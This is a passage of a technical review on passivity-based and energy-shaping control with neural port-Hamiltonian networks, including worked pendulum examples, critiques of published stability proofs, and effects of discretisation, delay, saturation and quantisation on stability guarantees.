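which has its minimum at the upright position if k > m g l. Along a trajectory,

dH_d/dt = θ̇ (m l² θ̈ + (k − m g l) sin θ) = θ̇ (u + k sin θ)

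The command u = −k sin θ − cθ̇ therefore gives dH_d/dt = −cθ̇². The sine term shapes the energy, and the velocity term injects the damping.

For a one-kilogram mass half a metre from the hinge, m g l is 4.9 newton metres. With k = 9.8, the closed loop behaves like a pendulum under reversed gravity, and c = 2.2 brings it upright with almost no overshoot. By LaSalle's argument, the pendulum converges to upright from any state that is within half a turn of upright and has H_d below 9.8 joules.

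This control law doesn't contain the mass, so the designer needs to know only an upper limit on the mass. If the mass is 50% larger than expected, m g l rises to 7.4 and the energy minimum stays at the top, but at twice the expected mass the minimum disappears.

### The matching equations

The calculation is harder when the motor cannot push every moving part directly. On the cart-pole, the motor pushes only the cart. Suppose the designer adds a potential energy V_a(s, θ), where s is the cart's position. The force u delivers power uṡ, so before any damping the total stays constant only if

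uṡ = −(∂V_a/∂s) ṡ − (∂V_a/∂θ) θ̇

This has to hold for every combination of velocities, so ∂V_a/∂θ must be zero. The added energy can therefore depend on the cart's position but not on the pole's angle, so the pole's potential energy still has its maximum when the pole is upright. The designer must also change the kinetic energy, which makes the loop respond as if its masses were different.

Interconnection and damping assignment (IDA-PBC) allows such changes. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the designer looks for a desired closed loop in port-Hamiltonian form,

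f_d(x) = (J_d − R_d)∇H_d

The command can change ẋ only along the columns of g. Let g⊥ be a matrix of full rank whose rows are perpendicular to those columns, so that g⊥g = 0. In the directions that the motor cannot reach, the plant must already behave as desired:

g⊥(f − f_d) = 0

These are the matching equations. If they hold, the command

u = (gᵀg)⁻¹gᵀ(f_d − f)

supplies the rest. The target is asymptotically stable if H_d has a strict minimum there and R_d has only positive eigenvalues.

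For the cart-pole, with four state variables and one command, there are three matching equations. The unknowns are H_d, six entries of J_d and ten entries of R_d, all of which may depend on the four state variables. The equations contain products of unknown entries and unknown derivatives of H_d, so they are nonlinear partial differential equations. A solution is useful only if H_d has its minimum at the target and R_d removes energy. Designers usually make the problem tractable by changing coordinates or making restrictive assumptions about the plant.

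Analysis by hand can also contain errors. *Correction to the paper "A robust IDA-PBC approach for handling uncertainties…"* (Donaire, Romero and Ortega, 2019) showed that the earlier paper's results and examples were incorrect.

### Networks as approximate solutions

*Total Energy Shaping with Neural Interconnection and Damping Assignment -- Passivity Based Control* (2021) searched for a solution by training a neural network with a loss that measures violations of the design conditions. Sanchez-Escalonilla Plaza, Zoboli and Jayawardhana (2024), in *Robust Neural IDA-PBC*, analysed the effects of errors that remain after training.

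Separate networks represent J_d, R_d and H_d. J_d is a skew-symmetric matrix built from the outputs of the first network. H_d is an input-convex network, shifted so that its minimum is zero and lies at the target. R_d is a symmetric matrix produced by its network, plus ρ times the identity. All eigenvalues of R_d are positive if ρ is larger than the magnitude of the symmetric matrix's most negative eigenvalue anywhere in the region, so the designer has to bound that eigenvalue.

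After training, a mismatch μ = g⊥(f_d − f) remains. The closed loop is then

ẋ = f_d(x) + e(x), with |e| ≤ ‖G⁻¹‖ |μ|

where G stacks gᵀ on top of g⊥. If r is the smallest eigenvalue of R_d, then

dH_d/dt ≤ −r|∇H_d|² + |∇H_d| |e|

and H_d falls wherever |e| < r|∇H_d|. This condition is hardest to meet near the target, where ∇H_d goes to zero.

The target stays asymptotically stable if the mismatch also vanishes there, with |e| ≤ κ|∇H_d| for some κ < r. The paper states this condition in terms of μ with the factor ‖G‖, but the proof requires 1/‖G⁻¹‖, which can be smaller. The two factors are equal if the rows of G are perpendicular unit vectors, which a designer can arrange for all three of the paper's test plants.

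The main theorem covers a mismatch that does not vanish. Outside a small sublevel set of H_d, the damping must outweigh the mismatch so that the state moves into the set. Inside the set, the mismatch and its derivatives must be small enough. The loop then has an asymptotically stable equilibrium in the set, usually close to the target but not exactly on it. The theorem proves that a sufficient threshold for the mismatch exists but does not give its value.

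A small mismatch with large derivatives can prevent the state from settling. Take H_d = ½(x₁² + x₂²) and the loop

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂ + 0.05 tanh(400x₁), ẋ₂ = −10x₁ − x₂

The mismatch never exceeds 0.05, and H_d falls whenever the state is more than 0.05 from the target. But the mismatch has slope 20 at the target, which makes the equilibrium there unstable. The loop has no other equilibrium, so the state circles the target at a distance of about 0.03 forever.

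Sanchez-Escalonilla Plaza and colleagues simulated a double pendulum with a motor at each joint, a cart-pole, and a mass on a nonlinear spring. Every trajectory settled at an equilibrium. They know of no exact solution of the matching equations for the cart-pole. Its state settled close to the target, and H_d rose slightly near the end, as the theorem allows. They also added damping to the double pendulum by increasing ρ, without retraining.

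The theorem's conditions must hold at every state in a region, but each round of training uses 512 random states. The paper checks the damping condition only along simulated trajectories, so a full guarantee would still require a verifier.

*Interconnection and Damping Assignment Passivity-Based Control using Sparse Neural ODEs* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2025) builds the closed loop from a small selection of simple functions. The resulting explicit formulas for the loop, including the leftover mismatch, make its stability easier to analyse. The method can also produce a steady oscillation instead of a resting state.

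### Conserved quantities that link plant and controller

The energy Casimir method connects the plant to a port-Hamiltonian controller rather than solving for a desired closed loop. It then looks for a Casimir function, a quantity that stays constant along every trajectory of the combined system. Adding this function to the total energy can move the minimum without affecting how the total changes over time.

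Xu, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2021), in *Neural Energy Casimir Control for Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, tested the method on a frictionless pendulum with angle q from the bottom and momentum p:

q̇ = p, ṗ = −sin q + u

The target is to hold it at 45 degrees. The basic controller integrates the velocity, ξ̇ = p, and commands u = −H_c′(ξ). Since q and ξ change at the same rate, q − ξ is constant, and so is any function K(q − ξ). The candidate Lyapunov function is

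V = ½p² + 1 − cos q + H_c(ξ) + K(q − ξ)

The full controller adds damping to the command and to its own state:

u = −H_c′(ξ) − 5p, ξ̇ = p − 6(H_c′(ξ) − K′(q − ξ))

This damping changes q − ξ, but substitution gives

dV/dt = −5p² − 6(H_c′(ξ) − K′(q − ξ))²

V therefore never rises, whatever functions the networks H_c and K represent. Training only has to place a minimum of V at the target. The loss contains the size of V's gradient at the target and a penalty if the smallest curvature there is below a chosen value a. If the loss ends at ℓ, the minimum lies within about

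ℓ / (a − ℓ)

of the target. The derivation drops higher-order terms, so the bound applies only when ℓ is small.

With a = 0.5, training reached a loss of 0.005. The measured distance was 0.0082, including an angle error of 0.3 degrees, within the bound of 0.0101. Simulations from ten random starting states all converged. An approximation error in this method moves the resting point but does not stop V from decreasing, whereas in neural IDA-PBC it can both move the resting point and stop V from decreasing.

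Xu and colleagues conclude that the region of attraction includes all angles and momenta between −2 and 2, because V is convex there. This conclusion doesn't follow, because this set of angles and momenta is not a sublevel set of V, and V also depends on the controller's state.

Networks are also unnecessary for this pendulum. The choices H_c′(ξ) = −0.707 + ξ and K′(s) = −0.707 + s − π/4 put the minimum exactly at 45 degrees and ξ = 0. The smallest curvature is then 0.84, so the training loss is zero. The experiment shows that the training works, but not that it can solve problems that are hard to solve by hand.

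Energy losses restrict the method because a conserved quantity cannot depend on a variable that loses energy directly. Friction in the hinge does not interfere, since it acts on the momentum, which q − ξ does not contain. In a leaky capacitor, however, the charge drains. Keeping the capacitor charged takes constant power, which a controller with a finite store of energy cannot supply indefinitely.

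### Learned models of the plant

Energy shaping requires a model of the plant, which a trained port-Hamiltonian network can provide. *Robust and Safe Autonomous Navigation for Systems with Learned SE(3) Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022) applies IDA-PBC to a learned model of a robot's position and orientation. When the matching equations have no exact solution, it uses the least-squares command, which leaves the unreachable part of f_d unmatched.

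Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, build stability into the model. Starting from an input-convex network φ, they subtract its tangent at a chosen equilibrium x₀ and add a small quadratic term:

H(x) = φ(x) − φ(x₀) − ∇φ(x₀)·(x − x₀) + c|x − x₀|², c > 0

A convex function never lies below its tangent, so H has a single minimum at x₀. For example, the softplus function log(1 + eˣ) with x₀ = 0 becomes log cosh(x/2) + cx². The damping matrix is R = LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, so it removes energy whenever ∇H is not zero. Without an input, every trajectory of the model then converges to x₀. If the equilibrium is unknown, x₀ can be a trained parameter too.

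Roth and colleagues found that these models were more accurate than purely data-driven ones on simulated and measured data, and avoided their instabilities. But the stability guarantee applies to the model, not the real system, and can make the model wrong. For example, a real pendulum has equilibria at the top and the bottom, but a model in which every trajectory converges to one point can have only one equilibrium.

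The non-convex energy of Nguyen and colleagues allows several stable equilibria. In the version that they plot, the factor that multiplies their network at a small distance d from an equilibrium is

s²(3 − 2s), where s is proportional to √(d² + δ²) − δ

and δ is a small constant. Each chosen equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the learned damping matrix has only positive eigenvalues there.

However, for small d, s grows with d² and the energy with d⁴. The model therefore has no stiffness at the equilibrium, and its period grows without limit as the swings shrink, whereas a real pendulum's period approaches a constant. This matters when an engineer designs a controller from the model's linearisation. The paper also describes an optional trained term that acts only near the equilibrium and can restore this stiffness.

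### Learning the model and the controller together

A model needs to be most accurate in the states the controller drives the plant through, but the controller depends on the model. In *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control*, Kamboj, Dey and Srivastava (2026) therefore alternate between training the model and the controller.

The method first fits a port-Hamiltonian model to trajectories recorded under constant commands. It then collects more data, some under constant commands and some under the current controller, and refits the model while the controller stays fixed. Next it fixes the model and trains the controller by backpropagation through simulation. If both were trained on a single combined loss, training could make the model less accurate whenever that made the controller appear better.

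For a pendulum, the controller has the form

u = −V_a′(q)/ĝ − K ĝ q̇

where V_a is a trained potential energy, K is a trained positive damping coefficient that can depend on state and time, and ĝ is the learned strength of the motor. The same law with fixed functions turned the pendulum's energy upside down at the start. The learned loop is passive for any V_a, but the target is stable only if the total energy has a strict minimum there, which is a result of training and not of the structure.

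The paper's theorem concerns the true plant. It assumes that, throughout a region and for every command the controller may give, the learned and true equations of motion differ by at most a fixed amount. The errors in the damping and input matrices must also have limits. Under these conditions, the desired energy of the true loop satisfies

dH_d/dt ≤ −(energy lost to damping) + b

where b shrinks to zero with the model errors.

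To bound the distance from the target, the paper adds the assumption that the learned loop loses energy at a rate of at least ρ|z − z_d|² − η. Here z is the state, z_d is the target and η is a tolerance. The state then approaches the smallest sublevel set of H_d that contains the ball of radius

√((b + η)/ρ)

For the tested plants, this radius is not a useful bound on position. Damping removes energy only while the plant moves, so the loss is zero at every resting state. The assumption can hold there only if η is at least ρ|z − z_d|². The radius is therefore at least the distance from the target to the farthest resting state in the region. If the region includes the hanging position and the target is upright, the radius is at least π, even with a perfect model. The inequality without the extra assumption is more informative. It limits the long-run average rate of energy loss to b, and therefore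 the average squared speed, as long as the state stays in the region.

All the tests are simulations, with a second set of equations serving as the "true" plant. The learned model of a planar pendulum was trained on trajectories lasting 0.15 seconds but predicted the motion accurately for 3 seconds. The controller swung both the learned and the true pendulum upright from a wide range of starting states.

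Kamboj and colleagues compared their trained controller with conventional ones that cancel gravity and spring forces before adding a quadratic energy. Their controller reduced average control effort from 7.10 to 4.03 on a pendulum with a torsion spring, and from 43.04 to 32.62 on a two-link version. In both cases it used the springs to help lift the pendulum, but the pendulum stopped slightly farther from the target.

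They suggest that a flatter energy minimum may explain the larger error on the single pendulum. Near a minimum, a constant torque error shifts the resting angle by the error divided by the stiffness at that minimum. For the half-metre pendulum with k = 9.8, the stiffness is 4.9 newton metres per radian, and an error of 0.1 newton metres causes a shift of 1.2 degrees. With k 10% above m g l, the same error causes a shift of about 12 degrees.

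### Errors in the readings

None of the tests of robust neural IDA-PBC, neural energy Casimir control or joint learning perturbed the measurements. The half-metre pendulum gives an idea of what such errors do. Let the angle reading be off by v₁ and the velocity reading by v₂. The motor then applies an extra torque w, and

dH_d/dt = wθ̇ − cθ̇², with |w| ≤ k|v₁| + c|v₂|

Damping injection thus gives the loop a passivity margin of c from w to the velocity. With k = 9.8 and c = 2.2, the L2 norm of the velocity is at most the sum of 4.5 times the L2 norm of the angle error, the L2 norm of the velocity error, and a constant that depends on the starting state.

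As before, a bound on velocity does not limit position. For small angles, a constant angle error v₁ shifts the resting point by

−k v₁ / (k − m g l)

An error of 1 degree shifts the equilibrium by 2 degrees when k = 9.8, but by about 11 degrees when k is 10% above m g l. The controller with the smaller k is more sensitive because its restoring torque only slightly exceeds the torque from gravity.

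For neural IDA-PBC, a reading error acts as an additional mismatch. With the slope bound L and the plant's sensitivity M from the earlier tolerance formula, H_d still falls wherever

r|∇H_d| > |e| + M L|v|

The state then ends up in a larger sublevel set, provided that set lies within the region where the conditions hold. The theorem's second conclusion, that the set contains a stable equilibrium, doesn't apply when the errors change, because the state may never come to rest.

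## Keeping the guarantee on a digital computer

The port-Hamiltonian gain proof treats the controller as a differential equation, but a computer updates the state ξ in steps. If the steps are too large, they can add energy where the differential equation would remove it.

### A lightly damped mode at 100 Hz

One example is a controller with two state variables, H = |ξ|²/2, J = [0, 10; −10, 0] and damping α = 0.1. With a zero reading, its state circles the origin at 10 radians per second, and the radius shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per second.

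The simplest way to compute this motion is forward Euler, ξ(k+1) = ξ(k) + hξ̇(k), where h is the time step. Each step follows the tangent to the circle and so tends to land outside it. One step multiplies the energy by

(1 − 0.1h)² + (10h)²

This factor is below 1 only if h is below about 0.002 seconds. At 100 Hz, h is 0.01 seconds and the energy grows by 0.8% per step, so the amplitude doubles every 1.7 seconds.

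The implicit midpoint rule evaluates the differential equation halfway between the old state and the new one. Its energy factor is

[(1 − 0.05h)² + (5h)²] / [(1 + 0.05h)² + (5h)²]

which is below 1 for every positive h. The table adds two common explicit methods from the Runge–Kutta family, which evaluate the equation at several trial points per step.

| Method | Largest stable step | Amplitude growth rate at 100 Hz (per second) |
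|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 0.002 s | +0.398 |
| Explicit midpoint (second order) | 0.044 s | −0.099 |
| Runge–Kutta (fourth order) | 0.28 s | −0.100 |
| Implicit midpoint | No limit | −0.100 |

*Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* uses the fourth-order method with one step per sampling period. This scheme would handle this mode well at 100 Hz, but the table covers only one linear controller, and a trained network can have faster modes.

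Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate compared discretization methods on a controller with three state variables and a margin ε of only 0.001, using a sine wave input and steps of 0.1 seconds. Forward Euler diverged, while a discrete-gradient method closely followed the continuous-time solution. They had used forward Euler to train their robot and microgrid controllers, and they note that this may reduce performance but does not affect the continuous-time guarantee. But an engineer who runs the same forward Euler update on the robot's computer is using a different controller from the continuous-time one, and the guarantee does not cover it.

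### Discrete gradients

A discrete gradient ∇̄H(ξ, ξ⁺) is a continuous function of the old state ξ and the new state ξ⁺ that satisfies

∇̄H(ξ, ξ⁺) · (ξ⁺ − ξ) = H(ξ⁺) − H(ξ), ∇̄H(ξ, ξ) = ∇H(ξ)

With one state variable, it is the difference quotient (H(ξ⁺) − H(ξ))/(ξ⁺ − ξ). With more variables there are many choices. The midpoint form, due to Gonzalez, starts from the ordinary gradient at the midpoint ξ_m = (ξ + ξ⁺)/2 and corrects it along the direction of the step:

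∇̄H = ∇H(ξ_m) + [H(ξ⁺) − H(ξ) − ∇H(ξ_m) · Δ] Δ / |Δ|², where Δ = ξ⁺ − ξ

To discretise the controller, replace the gradient by g = ∇̄H(ξ, ξ⁺) in both equations:

ξ⁺ − ξ = h([J − (αI + Λ)]g + Gy), z = Gᵀg

Multiplying the first equation by gᵀ gives the change in energy:

H(ξ⁺) − H(ξ) = h(z·y − gᵀ(αI + Λ)g) ≤ h(z·y − ε|z|²)

The left side follows from the definition of a discrete gradient, and the rest of the proof is the same as in continuous time. The discrete controller is therefore output strictly passive with the same margin ε, and its L2 gain is at most 1/ε, for every step size and every set of weights. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate add that the incremental gain carries over in the same way, but the gap in their continuous-time proof affects this claim too.

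If H is quadratic, the correction term is zero and the method is the implicit midpoint rule. For other energy functions, the midpoint rule alone can create energy. Suppose H is ξ²/2 for positive ξ and 7.5ξ² for negative ξ, with α = 1 and no reading. Starting from ξ = 1, a 4-second midpoint step moves ξ to −0.33 and raises the energy from 0.5 to 0.83. The discrete gradient step moves ξ to −0.15, where the energy is 0.17. A 4-second step is unrealistically long, but the example shows that the midpoint rule cannot be guaranteed to avoid creating energy at every step size.

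*A discrete gradient scheme for preserving QSR-dissipativity* (Karsai and Schulze, 2026) extends the method to other quadratic supply rates. In the paper's four test systems, including a pendulum, the energy balance held almost to machine precision, and halving the time step reduced the state error to about a quarter.

### The cost of an implicit step

The new state ξ⁺ appears on both sides of the update, so the computer has to solve an equation for it at every tick. It can do this by guessing ξ⁺, evaluating the right-hand side with that guess, and repeating with the result. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) uses this method for the midpoint rule, with an explicit step as the first guess.

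A simple condition guarantees convergence for the mean-value discrete gradient, which averages ∇H along the line from ξ to ξ⁺. Let c₂ be the largest curvature of H in magnitude, j the largest stretch factor of J, and Λ = 0. Each repetition then multiplies the error by at most

h c₂ √(α² + j²) / 2

If this number is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution and the repetition converges to it. For the mode at 10 radians per second, this requires h below 0.2 seconds, and at a sampling rate of 100 Hz each repetition reduces the error twentyfold. With longer steps, the equation can have several solutions. For example, when the earlier double-well controller is on its ridge with a zero reading, the equation has three solutions for any step over 4 seconds.

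Karsai and Schulze prove that a sufficiently small step has a unique solution near the current state if the functions involved are smooth and the gradient is not zero. They don't calculate how small the step must be. In their experiments, they used ten iterations of Newton's method per step. A fixed number of iterations makes the computing time predictable, but may leave a residual error r in the state equation. The energy balance is then off by g·r, so a designer can choose the tolerance for r based on how much energy error is acceptable.

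The command z = Gᵀg also depends on ξ⁺, so the computer cannot send it before solving the equation. For the linear controller 4/(s + 2) with G = 2 and ε = 0.5, the designer can solve it in advance:

ξ⁺ = ((1 − h)ξ + 2hy) / (1 + h), z = (2ξ + 2hy) / (1 + h)

A controller with a neural energy function usually has no such formula, and the solving time becomes a delay in the loop.

### Tests of integrators

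*Controlled oscillation modeling using port-Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026) compares the Gonzalez discrete gradient with the explicit midpoint method. It trains models, not controllers, of three simulated plants: a harmonic oscillator, a Duffing oscillator and an oscillator that sustains its own motion. The models predicted 5 seconds of motion at 100 steps per second. The table gives the median squared error over ten training runs, using the more accurate of two port-Hamiltonian formulations for each oscillator.

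| Oscillator | Discrete gradient, 25 samples | Explicit midpoint, 25 samples | Discrete gradient, 400 samples | Explicit midpoint, 400 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 0.000042 | 0.000049 | 0.0000048 | 0.0000037 |
| Duffing | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.00091 | 0.0092 |
| Self-sustained | 0.0017 | 0.014 | 0.000071 | 0.00014 |

The discrete gradient did better on both nonlinear oscillators, but it had the lower error in only 10 of 18 comparisons across both formulations and three training-set sizes. The reference trajectories also came from the Gonzalez method, which may have favoured the discrete gradient.

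The steps were short enough for the explicit method to work well. On an undamped harmonic oscillator at 1 Hz, it would add only about 0.2% to the energy over 5 seconds. These results therefore provide little evidence about long steps, where the discrete gradient's guarantee matters most.

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate also tested their discretisation only in simulation and left real systems to future work. The hardware trials described earlier, such as the cart-pole at 20 Hz and the TOCABI humanoid at 250 Hz, used other kinds of network.

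### Holding the command between ticks

Even if the discrete controller is passive, the loop can lose its stability guarantee. The hold circuit keeps the command constant between samples while the plant continues to move, and this can make the sampled plant lose its passivity.

Let a unit mass have velocity y at a tick, and let the motor apply a constant force u until the next. The velocity rises by hu, so its average over the interval is y + hu/2, and the motor delivers the energy

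h(uy + hu²/2)

The controller's calculation counts only huy. Adding the controller's inequality, with u = −z and a reading error v, gives

change in total energy ≤ h(z·v − (ε − h/2)|z|²)

The hold reduces the margin from ε to ε − h/2, where h is the sampling period. If h is below 2ε, the gain from v to the command is at most 1/(ε − h/2). With ε = 0.5, sampling at 100 Hz raises this bound from 2 to 2.02.

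For the controller 4/(s + 2), the limit of h = 1 second is exact. At that step size, the velocity becomes −ξ and the controller state becomes y at each tick, so the motion repeats every four ticks without shrinking. At larger step sizes the motion grows, even though the discrete controller is still passive.

For a mass m, the loss of margin is h/(2m), so lighter parts need faster sampling. The simulated wheeled robots had ε = 0.125 and a turning inertia of 0.34 kg·m². If we ignore friction and the coupling between driving and turning, this argument guarantees a finite gain only for steps below 0.085 seconds. At the 0.0625-second step used in their training simulation, a discrete-gradient controller would have a gain bound of about 30 instead of 8.

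*Passivity-Based Analysis of Sampled and Quantized Control Implementations* (Xu, Ozay and Gupta, 2018) derives a formula for this loss in nonlinear systems whose output changes at a limited rate for a given input. For the unit mass, the formula gives a loss of h, twice the exact value, and so would limit the step to 0.5 seconds.

Designers of haptic interfaces, motorised handles that let a user feel simulated objects, have long dealt with the same problem. Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems Application to haptic interfaces*, studied the passivity of such devices. For a simulated wall with stiffness K and damping B, the handle's own physical damping b must satisfy

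b > Kh/2 + B

A wall with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre at 1,000 Hz therefore requires more than 0.5 newton seconds per metre of physical damping, even if B is zero. Roberts, Moore and Colgate prove the bound rigorously in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound* and cover some cases with delay.

Another approach changes how the plant and computer exchange energy. *Discrete-Time Models for Implicit Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2015) constructs sampled plant models that remain passive when the command is held. For the unit mass, the sampled model is passive again if the controller reads the average velocity over the interval, because the held force times the distance travelled is exactly the work done. But the average is available only at the end of the interval, after the motor has applied the force.

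### Delay

A delay T shifts a sine wave of frequency ω by an angle ωT without changing its size. With the continuous controller, the unit-mass loop has the transfer function 4/(s(s + 2)). Its gain is 1 at 1.57 radians per second, where another 0.905 radians of lag would sustain an oscillation. The loop therefore loses stability at a delay of 0.905/1.57, or about 0.58 seconds. The table compares this limit with those for sampled versions of the controller.

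| Controller | Stability limit |
|---|---|
| Continuous, with a pure delay | Delay of 0.58 s |
| Discrete gradient, command held | Period of 1.00 s |
| Discrete gradient, command held and one period late | Period of 0.38 s |
| Forward Euler, command held | Period of 0.50 s |

These limits apply only to a unit mass. The original guarantee covered every passive plant, and any delay breaks it. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the controller's output lags its input by more than 90 degrees at frequencies starting just above 14 radians per second, so it can feed energy into the plant at those frequencies. A one-kilogram part that vibrates at 20 radians per second would then need a friction coefficient of its own of about 0.02 newton seconds per metre to stay stable.

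### Motors that saturate

A motor that clips large commands no longer applies the z in the controller's energy calculation, so the energy terms of plant and controller may not cancel. The controller 4/(s + 2) keeps its margin anyway. Let ẑ be its output 2ξ after clipping, and let the storage function S have slope ẑ/2 with respect to ξ. Then

dS/dt = ẑy − ẑξ ≤ ẑy − 0.5ẑ²

because ẑ has the same sign as 2ξ and is never larger in size. With two or more state variables, clipping can destroy passivity. A controller that behaves like a lightly damped mass on a spring, with its velocity as the output, can then give out more energy in each cycle than it receives, for a suitable sequence of readings.

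One remedy is an energy function with a limited slope, such as log cosh, which keeps the command from ever reaching the motor's limit but causes windup. The other is to scale the reading by the same factor as the command. If the motor can apply only 40% of z, the controller sends 0.4z and also multiplies its reading by 0.4. The power at the port still matches, since 0.4z·y = z·(0.4y), and the margin does not shrink. The controller also stores less energy while the motor is saturated, which reduces windup. In discrete time, the scaling factor becomes another unknown in the implicit equation.

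Neither remedy gives the motor more force, so for an unstable plant such as the falling pole, a designer still has to calculate or verify the region from which the motor can recover it.

### Sensors and arithmetic with finite precision

A sensor that rounds to the nearest step introduces a measurement error of at most half a step. If the unit mass has a velocity sensor with steps of 0.01 metres per second, the error is at most 0.005 metres per second, and the 100 Hz bound limits the long-run root-mean-square command to about 0.01 newtons. The gain guarantee still holds, but the mass is no longer guaranteed to converge to exact rest.

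Xu and colleagues model quantisation as a small, constant supply of energy at each time step. If the loop keeps a positive margin and a large state must show up in the loop's inputs and outputs within a fixed number of time steps, the state ends up in a bounded set. Finer quantisation makes this set smaller. Their quantiser rounds towards zero, so its error can reach a full quantisation step, and a mass moving more slowly than one quantisation step per second appears to be at rest.

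Rounding the weights is less harmful to a port-Hamiltonian controller than to a network with a Lyapunov certificate. The certificate applies to specific weights, so a designer may have to verify the network again after rounding. The port-Hamiltonian guarantee holds for any weights, provided that J stays skew-symmetric and the program recomputes α from the rounded G. If rounding raises G from 2 to 2.1 and α stays at 2, the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

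Rounding the controller's state is riskier. Suppose a processor stores ξ in steps of 0.001 and runs the controller 4/(s + 2) at 1,000 Hz. When the reading is zero, ξ should fall by about 0.002ξ per tick. Once ξ is below 0.25, this change is less than half a step and rounds to zero, so the command can stay stuck at up to 0.5 newtons indefinitely. At 100 Hz, the largest stuck command is about 0.05 newtons. Faster sampling reduces the effect of the hold but makes this problem worse, so ξ may need more digits than the weights. The computed gradient can also contain rounding errors, which disturb the energy balance just as an unfinished implicit solution does.

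### Finding the fault in a log

If the computer records ξ, the reading y that the controller received, and its computed output z, an engineer can check the energy inequality at every tick:

r(k) = H(ξ(k+1)) − H(ξ(k)) − h(z(k)·y(k) − ε|z(k)|²)

For a correct discrete-gradient controller, r never exceeds the solver's tolerance. With forward Euler at 100 Hz, the lightly damped mode pushes r above that tolerance at the first tick, long before the mode's amplitude has visibly grown. The log should also record the command the motor actually applied and when it took effect.

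| Fault | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| Step too coarse for the integrator | r is positive, and the controller's energy grows even with a zero reading |
| Implicit solver stops too early | r is sometimes positive, and more iterations remove the effect |
| Hold or delay | r stays at or below zero while the plant oscillates, and the applied command lags the computed one |
| Saturation | The applied command has flat tops while ξ keeps moving |
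| Coarse sensor | Readings repeat a few values, and a small oscillation persists whose size depends on the sensor's step |
| Rounded controller state | ξ stays constant for many ticks although its computed rate of change is not zero |
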